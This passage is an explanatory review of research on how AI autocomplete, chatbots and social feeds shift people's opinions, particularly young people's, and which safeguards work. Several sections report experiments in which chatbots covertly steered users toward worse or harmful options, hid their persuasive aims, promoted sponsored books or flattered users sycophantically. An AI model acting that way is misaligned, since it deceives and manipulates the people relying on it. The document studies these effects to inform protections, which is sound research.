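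Many email programs and word processors have built-in writing assistants that suggest the next words. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people whose assistant favored one side were twice as likely to take that side in their paragraph, and more likely to hold that opinion afterwards.

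Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues have since run two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second saw AI suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third read the AI's arguments as a list before they started writing.

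People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. That equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than most openly persuasive chatbots achieved. Reading the list had a smaller effect. The roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions also shifted. People who turned down arguments for testing were probably more critical of it to begin with, so a difference between the groups can't easily explain this finding.

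In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of the control group did not. Most users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and denied being influenced by them. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. However, the experiment had at least four groups, averaging fewer than 300 people each, so it could have missed a modest benefit from telling them.

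*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible account of why a suggestion might still affect a writer who rejects it, though interviews and observation can't settle the question. In this account, people who write with AI stop searching their memory for ideas and start judging and elaborating the ones on the screen. A 16-year-old writing a school essay on fracking may then spend her time on the assistant's three arguments and never recall the one her teacher mentioned. Williams-Ceci also suggests that people may infer their opinion from what they have just written, or adjust it to match.

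The experiments measured opinions only shortly after writing, so the half-point shift should be compared with the immediate effect of a conversation, not with eight weeks of exposure. They also ensured heavy exposure, because every participant had to write about the subject. Mor Naaman, another member of the team, warns in Science News Explores' *Sneaky* that a biased model with many users could affect public attitudes widely. That would depend on how many users write about the subject and how often.

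### Advice with a hidden aim

People who ask for a recommendation are even more exposed. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker or weight-loss medication to buy, or how to deal with low self-esteem or a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Participants then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again.

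One experiment compared three AI advisers. The first was neutral, the second had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and the third had the same instruction plus a set of established influence tactics. The slanted advisers raised the share of people who preferred the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 87% of people still called the adviser with only the hidden instruction helpful, and 79% said the same of the one that also used influence tactics.

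These decisions were hypothetical, and most people had no firm view about them. One type of bad option was a product that did not exist, which a buyer would soon discover. A teenager whom an adviser steers towards blaming himself for a quarrel has no similar way to find out that he was misled, so the smaller figure for emotional decisions is more worrying.

Expertise does not seem to offer much protection. In Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, from the AI company Anthropic and its fellows programme, 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analysed data with an AI agent and then made a policy recommendation. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip selected one of two defensible options, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

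Both options were defensible, so going along with the agent was not a mistake. It is more troubling that when the specialists explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. If trained analysts overlook such influence within a single task, a survey that asks young people whether a chatbot has changed their views will probably miss much of it.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

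In all these experiments, researchers gave the system its slant. Commercial models may also lean one way because of their training, and the evidence on whether this matters is mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they gave information in their usual way. The estimate of the latter effect was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

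*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found otherwise in an experiment in which about 600 people talked to a model aloud. No version of the model was instructed to persuade, but every version shifted opinions compared with a control group, including the one with no assigned opinion. The spoken format and the choice of subject may each make a difference. For now, the risk from slant that a company adds deliberately is better established than the risk from slant that a model picks up by accident.

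### Repeated conversations and the people who report changing

Repetition can gradually change people's judgments when they have little to base them on. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a 2024 laboratory study, participants judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and each time saw a slightly biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgments became more biased.

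Opinions on public issues appear more stable. In the Talk2AI project, described in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians aged 18 to 69 talked to one of four models once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics in all four conversations. The study tests repetition without a hidden slant, and the website even suggested ways to challenge the models.

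After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they still held their original view and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The first rating typically differed by only about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next, and people who started out highly convinced rarely became less so. Yet many of them reported a fair amount of change, so a conversation can evidently feel influential without weakening the opinion it was about.

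People who trusted AI more reported more change, and so did people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or enjoyed demanding mental work more. Together with dozens of other measurements, these traits explained about a third of the variation in reported change, and predictions for individuals were still off by about 25 points.

The paper's title claims more than this design can support. Every participant talked to a model, so there was no control group to show how people would have changed over four weeks without one. An agreeable person may also report a change of mind out of politeness. People who trusted AI more also rated the model as more human, which suggests that some people simply rated it more generously. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations, so those with little patience for chatbots had probably left.

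Age was not among the main predictors of reported change, although older participants held on to their original views more firmly. If trust matters more than age, a trusting 50-year-old may be easier to influence than a sceptical 20-year-old. But the youngest participants were 18, and a 13-year-old who has used chatbots since primary school may trust them in ways no adult in the sample did.

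## What surveys, interviews and voting data show about young people

Surveys, interviews and classroom studies can reach people under 18 and show what they see, trust and believe in ordinary life. But without random assignment, a link between the feeds or chatbots they use and what they believe can have several explanations.

In a survey of 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, those who used AI when they were in distress were more likely to report poor mental health. Kayla Anderson, the charity's head of research, says in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that AI may be contributing to the distress, or pupils already in distress may be turning to AI. Something else, such as bullying, could also lead to both. If a survey finds that boys who watch misogynistic videos hold misogynistic views, the same three kinds of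 explanation are possible.

### Political news on TikTok

GenForward, a survey project at the University of Chicago, compares young adults from different ethnic groups. The table shows some of its results for Americans aged 18 to 26, in percentages, as reported in Wong (2026), *How TikTok Shapes Young People's Politics*.

| | White | Asian American or Pacific Islander | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
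| Use social media for political news at least weekly (2024) | 72 | 70 | 79 | 67 |
| Shared news about recent political events (2025) | 31 | 28 | 18 | 14 |
| Raised or donated money online (2025) | 5 | 25 | 4 | 16 |

Young Black adults were the most likely to get political news from social media but much less likely than young white adults to share it. Seeing more political posts evidently doesn't always make people more active. The figures come from surveys in different years, and Wong gives no sample sizes, so small differences between groups may be due to chance.

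Among young Black adults, 25% watched cable or national television news every week, compared with 69% of Black adults over 65. Young people may therefore see less from other sources that could counter a slanted feed. The published results don't show whether heavy users of social media hold different opinions from light users. Even if the results did show a difference, political interest could explain both how much people use social media and what they think.

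GenForward also ran eight focus groups in April 2026. Nathan, a 25-year-old who leans Republican, worried that people who see only left-wing or only right-wing videos will no longer be able to talk to each other. Two of the other participants Wong quotes are 34 and 42, so their concerns about truth on social media aren't evidence about young adults. None of the quoted participants says a feed changed their own opinion. People tend to think the media influence others more than themselves (the third-person effect), so worries about other people's feeds are weak evidence of influence.

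### What British children say about their feeds

For Plan International UK's *TikTok's drip-feed of misogyny forces boys and girls into separate online worlds* (2026), the research firm CHILDWISE asked a representative sample of 1,440 British children aged 7 to 17 (752 boys, 677 girls and 11 non-binary children) how online content affected them. The survey ran in February and March 2026. Most said they regularly saw messages online telling them how to look, behave or dress, or which careers and interests to pursue (70% of girls and 67% of boys). Fewer said that online content had stopped them acting, dressing or behaving in ways they wanted to (32% of girls and 23% of boys).

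The 3-point difference in exposure could easily be due to chance. The 9-point difference in behaviour is less likely to be, since its margin of error is about 4.6 points. Messages aimed at girls may be harsher, or girls may be quicker to notice or admit an effect.

To answer the question, children must identify what caused their own behaviour, which is difficult even for adults. A boy who has absorbed the idea that men don't cry may not feel that anything has stopped him, and so answer no. A girl may blame a video for a choice she made because of her classmates. "Online" also includes group chats and comments, so the 32% and 23% do not measure the effect of recommender systems. The answers also don't show whether beliefs changed, since a girl who stops wearing a dress because she fears mockery may still think she should be free to wear it.

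CHILDWISE also held workshops with secondary school pupils in London and Cardiff, where boys said it was normal for men to be providers and women to be carers. Plan International UK's *Tackling online harm* quotes Daniel, a 16-year-old from London, on videos he watched at the age of 10 or 11: "I started thinking I needed those traditional values to be successful." Daniel is describing a change in his own beliefs, and his account suggests that such a change can come from a boy's wish to imitate someone who seems successful. But he is recalling events from about five years earlier, when the pandemic had also disrupted his schooling, and one account can't show how common such changes are.

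### Plan's six test accounts

The researchers also ran six TikTok accounts for fictional 13- to 16-year-olds with interests such as football, gaming, dance and music. They used each account for up to 20 minutes a day for five days and engaged only with videos that matched the fictional teenager's interests. The boys' and girls' feeds differed clearly within the first 20 minutes. Girls' accounts received videos about beauty and luxury, while boys' accounts received videos glorifying wealth, strength and emotional isolation, along with misogynistic messages.

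Some accounts received videos about self-harm and suicide after less than two hours of total use. Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’* describes an account that posed as a 13-year-old girl interested in music, dance and drama. Its feed moved to videos about mental health and sadness, then to videos about suicide, self-harm and substance abuse.

Because these accounts were never used to seek out or interact with harmful videos, they are better evidence about ordinary users than accounts scripted to watch such content. But they don't show whether TikTok treats boys and girls differently. A football fan's account and a dance fan's account would probably receive different videos whatever the user's gender. To separate the effect of gender from that of interests, researchers would have to give a boy's account and a girl's account the same interests.

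### How far minors trust chatbots

In a Google survey of more than 6,000 British teenagers, 77% said they always or often consider whether what they find online can be trusted (Rojas, 2026, *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*). Teenagers may say this because it sounds responsible, and the question covers everything online, not just chatbots.

American teenagers aged 13 to 17 are sceptical of AI for many tasks, such as hiring and medical diagnosis. But McClain and colleagues found that about a third think AI would teach a skill better than a person would, and about a quarter think it would do worse. One in ten do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. If a chatbot has a hidden slant, teenagers may therefore encounter it most often, and with the least suspicion, when doing schoolwork.

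*Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed questionnaires from 152 pupils at three schools in Shanghai, with an average age of 16. Pupils rated 12 statements about chatbots' competence, good intentions and risks on a scale of 1 to 5, so total trust scores could range from 12 to 60, with a midpoint of 36. Boys averaged 39.1 and girls 34.5, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

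Qiu and colleagues describe the teenagers' trust as relatively high, but the average score was 36.2, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. The impression of high trust comes mainly from interviews with 15 experienced users aged 16 to 19, who relied on chatbots for schoolwork. One said that when unsure of an answer, they would definitely believe a chatbot that gave a different one. The same pupil avoided telling chatbots much about themselves, partly because of social media videos about AI. A teenager can trust a chatbot's homework answers without trusting its intentions, but a single score combines the two kinds of trust.

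Fourteen of the 15 interviewees had received bad answers, including invented references and misread questions. Most kept using chatbots anyway, and many blamed how they had phrased their request. This habit is worrying because rephrasing can't fix an answer that is wrong or one-sided by design. However, Qiu and colleagues chose experienced chatbot users, so pupils who had given up on chatbots after a few errors were unlikely to be included.

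### What children think makes a chatbot trustworthy

*Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which 63 American pupils, aged about 7 or between 12 and 14, talked to a chatbot about dinosaurs, astronomy or shoes for three to ten minutes. Most trusted its answers, and some said they trusted them as they would a teacher's or a friend's. About half said they wouldn't tell it a secret or ask it for advice.

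Some pupils tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer. One asked how big a Tyrannosaurus was and which dinosaurs could fly, then concluded from the correct replies that the chatbot was reliable. This kind of test can catch factual errors, but a chatbot with a hidden slant could still pass, since all its facts may be true. Another pupil asked for its favourite shoe brand. The chatbot had no favourite, but it named hers, Nike, which delighted her and made her like it more.

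In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues asked 115 American pupils to build chatbots. The pupils set how confident their chatbot should sound and how openly it should explain its limits, each on a scale from 1 to 3. The table shows the average settings.

| Pupils' age | Confidence | Openness about limits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
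| 10 to 13 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14 to 18 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Younger pupils preferred chatbots that sounded certain, while older pupils preferred ones that admitted their limits. If children under 14 take certainty as a sign of reliability, a confident falsehood may persuade them more easily than it would a 17-year-old. But the youngest group worked in rural classrooms, the middle group at a summer camp, and the oldest group, which had only 15 pupils, online. The differences may reflect the setting or how the pupils were selected as much as their age.

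Pupils aged 10 to 13 built 34 chatbots for a hobby and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil still called such a chatbot trustworthy because it did what it was meant to do. This complicates surveys of trust, because a 12-year-old who calls a chatbot trustworthy may mean that it works rather than that its answers are true.

### Do children conform to machines more than adults do?

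*Children conform, adults resist* (2018), a laboratory experiment by Vollmer, Read and colleagues, provides some causal evidence on this. Participants judged which of several lines matched another in length, a task with an obvious answer. Before each participant answered, three small robots sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots. The 43 children, aged 7 to 9, answered correctly 87% of the time when alone and 75% with the robots present. About three quarters of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'.

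The experiment shows that machines can influence young children's answers even when the children can see the truth. It doesn't show that the children believed the robots, because they may have been reluctant to disagree. The result may not hold for teenagers, and a row of robots in the same room may exert more pressure than text on a phone.

However, Ozturk and colleagues cite an experiment in which school-age children were more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults were, and grew more sceptical with age. They also cite a review which found that older children are less likely than younger ones to treat machines as human, but more likely to trust the information machines give them. The evidence doesn't show that young people generally defer to machines more than adults do.

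### Young voters' shift towards Trump

Voting data cover millions of young adults but include no information about their feeds. Between 2020 and 2024, Donald Trump's share of the vote rose much more among Americans aged 18 to 29 than in the electorate as a whole, where it rose by 3 percentage points. The table shows how this age group voted, in percentages, according to the exit polls and AP VoteCast, a large survey of voters.

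| | Biden, 2020 | Trump, 2020 | Harris, 2024 | Trump, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit polls | 60 | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| AP VoteCast | 61 | 36 | 51 | 47 |

Part of the shift may have come from turnover in the age group. A third of the people aged 18 to 29 in 2024 had been too young to vote in 2020, and the oldest third of the 2020 group had since turned 30. If nobody else had changed their vote and turnout had stayed the same, 57% of the newcomers would have had to vote for Trump to produce the exit polls' result. The newcomers may well have been more Republican than the rest of the group. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2025, voters aged 18 to 21 preferred Republicans for Congress by about 12 points, while those aged 22 to 29 preferred Democrats by about 6. But the Democrats' lead among those older voters was still far smaller than Biden's had been in 2020, so turnover is unlikely to explain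 the whole shift.

Young voters elsewhere have moved in different directions. In German exit polls, the far-right AfD's share of voters aged 18 to 24 rose from 7% in 2021 to 21% in 2025, roughly its share of the whole electorate. The socialist Left party's share of this age group rose even more, from 8% to 25%. In South Korea's 2022 presidential election, about 59% of men under 30 voted for the conservative candidate, while 58% of women under 30 voted for his main opponent. Feeds might have contributed to all of these changes, but a simple theory that they push young people to the right would not predict the German Left's rise or young Korean women's votes.

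### Prices, housing, gender and candidates

American consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the 2020 and 2024 elections, and mortgage rates rose from under 3% to almost 7%. Older homeowners gained from rising house prices, while young adults who rented faced higher rents and had little prospect of buying. Voters unhappy with the economy often turn against the governing party, and governing parties lost support in nearly every developed country that voted in 2024. The economy could therefore explain why young Americans shifted more than older ones, even if feeds had no effect.

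Prices are a weaker explanation for the difference between men and women. In AP VoteCast, men under 30 went from favouring Biden by about 15 points to favouring Trump by about 14. Women under 30 still favoured the Democrat, but the margin fell from 32 points for Biden to about 18 for Harris. One possible cause is that young men and women receive different feeds, as Plan International UK's accounts did. Others include disputes over feminism, differences in education and jobs, and Trump's deliberate appeal to young men through podcasts. The Democratic candidate had also changed from an elderly man to a woman who had served in an unpopular government.

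The growth of TikTok fits the timing of the shift, but so do rising prices and rents. Suppose 40% of young voters regularly got their news from TikTok, and 3 in every 100 of them switched to Trump because of it, an effect similar to those in several persuasion experiments. His share among young voters would have risen by 1.2 points, compared with the total rise of 7 to 11 points. Feeds could have had a larger effect over four years, but the voting figures provide no evidence of that.

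The shift may not have lasted either. In the November 2025 elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey, exit polls showed voters under 30 choosing the Democrats by about two to one or more. The comparison is rough because these were different elections with lower turnout, but such a large lead counts against the idea that TikTok had permanently fixed young adults' politics.

### What natural experiments add

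Sometimes a platform or faster internet reaches one place before another for reasons unrelated to people's opinions. Researchers can then compare how opinions change in the two places, much as in an experiment. Suppose support for rent control rises from 50% to 54% at a college that has just gained access to a new app, and from 50% to 52% at a similar college that hasn't. If support would otherwise have risen equally at both colleges, the app raised it by 2 percentage points.

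*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) studied the effect of Facebook's early spread across 775 American colleges. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is good causal evidence that a platform affected young adults' mental health, but not that it changed their beliefs. It also isn't evidence about recommender systems, because Facebook had no news feed for most of that period.

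Studies of political effects generally cover adults of all ages. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, found that the spread of mobile internet across 116 countries reduced approval of governments, particularly where the internet was uncensored, and helped populist parties in Europe. Some of the effect may come from accurate news about corruption, so a loss of confidence isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation.

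Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, compared American counties where Twitter caught on early because some residents attended a 2007 festival that promoted it with other counties. More Twitter use slightly lowered Trump's vote share in 2016 and 2020. In 2023, switching on the same platform's algorithm made users' opinions more conservative. A platform's political effect can evidently change within a few years.

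Natural experiments on access also measure the combined effect of every use of a platform, from private messages to recommended videos. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, could provide better evidence on minors. Researchers could compare teenagers who lost access for two years with slightly older ones who lost it for only a few months. But many banned teenagers may find ways around the age checks, and differences between the groups could reflect age as well as access.

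### Why there are few persuasion trials with minors

A trial that randomly assigned 14-year-olds to a slanted feed would answer the question more directly, but researchers would struggle to get it approved. They normally need a parent's permission and the child's agreement. Under US federal rules, ethics boards can ordinarily approve research with no direct benefit to the children only if the risk is minimal or slightly higher. Researchers would have difficulty meeting that standard with a study that might leave a teenager with a false belief about vaccines or a worse body image.

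Hiding a slant from participants also makes consent difficult. The experiment works only if participants don't know the slant's direction, but parents can hardly give informed consent without knowing it, and parents who know may tell their children. Researchers can reveal the slant afterwards, but a correction may not remove the whole effect. If cautious parents refuse more often than others, the children who take part will differ from those who don't.

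The need for permission also keeps samples small. Qiu and colleagues approached four schools in Shanghai, and one declined. The other three distributed the survey through class groups for parents, which produced only about 50 usable questionnaires per school. A trial needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 SD. At the Shanghai rate, that would take more than 60 schools, and families would have to do far more than complete an eight-minute survey.

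Researchers who want to change the feed need either a platform's cooperation or software that works on phones, where teenagers do most of their scrolling. A company has little to gain from a study that might show its product changes children's beliefs.

Low-risk experiments with teenagers are possible. Arceneaux and colleagues, for example, had 803 teenagers read invented tweets. Ethics boards would probably also be more willing to approve a trial that removed slanted videos than one that added them. But in the adult experiments, removing content or switching off an algorithm often had no detectable effect on opinions, whereas switching one on did. The trials that are easiest to justify with minors may therefore be the most likely to miss an effect. Trials with 18- and 19-year-olds, who can consent for themselves, would avoid some of these problems, but their results might not apply to 13-year-olds.

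### Data donation

Data donation gives researchers real viewing records without changing anybody's feed. Any TikTok user covered by the GDPR, the European data protection law that Britain also adopted, can download their own data and share it with researchers. According to the British research company Revealing Reality, the file lists every video the user watched in a given period and when they watched it. Researchers can use it to see which accounts and advertisements a child saw most and which videos held their attention.

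Revealing Reality collected data in 2026 by several methods, including a small test of data donation. It also piloted ConnectLive with 23 British children. This tool records how many minutes a child spends on each app and can ask short questions straight after a scrolling session. These records show what real children watched rather than what a test account was shown, and they don't rely on a child remembering hundreds of clips for a survey.

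Suppose researchers question 2,000 teenagers about immigration in September and again in December, then ask for their TikTok histories for the months between. Comparing teenagers who held the same opinion in September would show whether those who watched a larger number of videos hostile to immigration became more hostile to it themselves. This method is much better than a single survey because it establishes that the viewing came before the change. But a teenager might have made a new friend in October who shared both the videos and the opinions, and researchers would wrongly attribute the friend's influence to the feed.

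Researchers could also use donated histories to build counterfactual bots on TikTok, which would help to separate a teenager's own choices from the algorithm's influence. However, they would still need parents' permission, and teenagers with something embarrassing in their history may refuse to share it. The most informative design would combine donation with random assignment. For example, researchers could offer a random half of the teenagers a more varied feed and use the donated records to check what the teenagers actually watched.

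## Safeguards tested in experiments

Researchers have run randomised experiments on safeguards such as school lessons on how chatbots persuade, developers' warnings above the chat, and changes to a platform's ranking formula. Most participants were adults, and only the school trials set out to study minors.

### Warnings before a conversation with a chatbot

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants an AI literacy lesson of a few sentences. They told these participants that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot then argued against most participants' existing views, on housing policy in the first experiment and on one of 15 political questions in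 the second.

The warning reduced the change in opinion by an average of 48% across topics, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw no warning moved by about 8 points, and the warning reduced this by about 2 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, and the 8-point figure is very uncertain. The warning clearly helped, but the reduction may have been less than half.

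Telling people they are talking to an AI does not make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a persuasive chatbot. Opinion moved by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label gave almost no one new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot.

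A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. They also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and favoured stronger penalties against it, so a campaign has a reason to avoid this disclosure. They did not end the conversation sooner, but they had to complete two rounds, whereas people in a real campaign could leave at once.

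Telling people about a motive therefore seems to matter more than telling them about the technology. The details of the motive may matter less, since in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable benefit beyond that of the general warning. However, with only about 400 people per group, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

### Discerning or merely distrustful?

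Neither of the experiments above included both an accurate chatbot and a misleading one, so they can't show whether a warning makes people more discerning or only more distrustful. Suppose the two chatbots each move opinion by 10 points without a warning. If a warning cuts both effects to 5, people have become more distrustful but no better at telling the chatbots apart. If it cuts the accurate chatbot's effect to 9 and the misleading one's to 4, people have become more discerning.

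A survey experiment with 2,144 American adults shows that distrust can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) chose people who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the economists' view.

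Before talking to ChatGPT, some participants read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others saw a stronger warning, which also described political ties between that party and the head of OpenAI and included a photo of him with one of its leaders. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the belief ChatGPT argued against fell by 1.20 points among participants who saw no warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the stronger one. Among people who had held the belief firmly, 34% of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning.

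The warning thus weakened a correction that most economists would call accurate. It also slightly reduced general trust in chatbots and made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. People who were warned wrote more and argued more, rather than withdrawing from the conversation. A politician who tells supporters that a chatbot is against them could protect their mistaken beliefs as well as their sound ones.

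In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warning people that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts made no detectable difference. People may have ignored the warning because it was even-handed and mentioned no motive.

Orchinik and Rand's warning seems to have had a smaller side effect. Trust in AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which could be due to chance. But the experiments did not test whether the warning led people to reject accurate corrections, such as one about vaccines, even if they still trusted AI in general.

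There is slight evidence that a longer lesson can improve discernment. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 American adults. Some played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers, chose replies that people would rate highly, and saw how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then interacted with an AI that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel.

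The lesson cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%, though the plausible range is wide, from almost no reduction to about two thirds. If half of the people without the lesson were persuaded, a 42% cut would mean that about 37% of those who took it were. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the AI with no cause ($43 compared with $61). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so the differences may reflect who agreed to pay rather than better judgement.

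The wording of a warning can also matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments on medical decisions in which people were told the AI's error rate. They were less likely to follow incorrect suggestions or pick up the AI's bias when the wording stressed how often the AI was wrong rather than how often it was right. This is closer to discernment, provided that people still follow the correct suggestions.

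### Where warnings fail

Warnings have been less effective when the AI helps with a task than when it debates. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people using an ordinary search engine, 22% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those using a chatbot that promoted those books.

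When a chatbot's promoted books came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, the share of people who chose one was lower, at 55%. The difference could be due to chance, although the data also fit a reduction of up to about 12 points. The chatbot was less persuasive when it was told to hide its promotion, with 41% choosing a sponsored book, but only about one person in seven noticed any steering. Labels can't help in such cases because they depend on someone disclosing the promotion.

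Detailed warnings about sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them, changed how people saw the system but did not reliably reduce its influence, according to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). Warnings also did not protect people from the slanted writing assistant in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments.

One possible reason is that a warning prompts people to argue back. Participants argued back in both the British experiment and the one on economic beliefs. A 17-year-old who accepts half a sentence from a writing assistant has nobody to argue with and may not notice anything to dispute.

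Flagging manipulative replies during a conversation may work better than a warning at the start. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 American adults seek advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief, such as one favouring risky financial decisions. For about half of them, the screen began to flag manipulative replies after the third one. Users could click to see the phrase, the tactic and its possible aim. The beliefs of those who had the flags moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.3 points among the others.

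That figure measures the benefit of flags based on nearly perfect information, because the software that raised them could read the chatbot's own plan for each reply. The researchers also tried to detect manipulation from the text alone. Two of them agreed only moderately on which tactics the replies contained, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. Until detection from text improves, a parent can't install such a tool to monitor another company's chatbot.

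The experiment included 74 people aged 18 to 25, about 37 in each group. A comparison among them alone would have a margin of error of about 11 points, nearly as large as the effect itself. The experiment therefore can't show whether flags protect young adults more or less than other people.

The experiments on political persuasion and hidden aims measured beliefs right after the conversation. If about 40% of a chatbot's effect remains after a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the 6-point benefit of disclosure in the British experiment would shrink to about 2.5 points. It could shrink further if people remember the arguments but forget why they distrusted them, a pattern psychologists call the sleeper effect. A teenager who uses a chatbot every day may also stop reading a warning that always appears.

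### Letting users steer the feed

Settings that let people adjust a feed also let them make it more one-sided. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested such settings in 2021 with 102 American voters. Each voter rated 30 political articles in about an hour. Half could only vote articles up or down. The others also had sliders for viewing and changing the political lean of their recommendations and the share of each of 11 topics. The software based 40% of an article's score on the predicted chance of an up-vote and 60% on how well the article matched the user's settings.

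People whose recommendations started out fairly extreme used the sliders to moderate them. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 2 is most partisan, their articles became about 0.4 points less extreme, while those of similar people without sliders hardly changed. People who started with the most moderate articles ended up with slightly more extreme ones. The political variety of the articles fell by about the same amount with and without sliders, because many people replaced a one-sided selection with a uniformly centrist one.

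These results are only suggestive because each subgroup had about 17 people. The study measured which articles the software recommended, not what anyone came to believe. Sliders made people more aware of how narrow their recommendations were, but they would not reveal an owner's hidden slant if the owner also decided which articles counted as neutral.

### A safety campaign that increased use

A platform can also try to counter harm by promoting helpful videos. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed one such attempt on a Chinese app similar to TikTok. For a week in spring 2022, the platform gave a random 10% of users a better chance of seeing short videos in which celebrities told them to go to sleep. It added a bonus to those videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and removed it once a user had received one of the videos.

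The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Yet only 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second.

The likely explanation is that the recommender system had little data on whether some users liked celebrity videos, because it had been showing them few. When these users watched a reminder to the end, the system treated this as a sign of interest and recommended more celebrity content. The changes in people's feeds after the bonus had ended support this explanation.

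The experiment measured use rather than beliefs, but a campaign about body image could have the same effect. If a worried 15-year-old watches a whole video in which a popular fitness creator warns against extreme diets, the feed may then show more fitness creators. A platform could try to prevent this by excluding reactions to safety videos from its ranking data, but the experiment did not test this.

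### Rewarding approval across political divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. Suppose 90% of rent control's supporters and 10% of its opponents like one post, while 60% of supporters and 50% of opponents like another. A feed that ranks posts by approval from the user's own side will show a supporter the first post. A simple bridging rule ranks each post by the lower of its two figures, so it places the second post (50%) above the first (10%).

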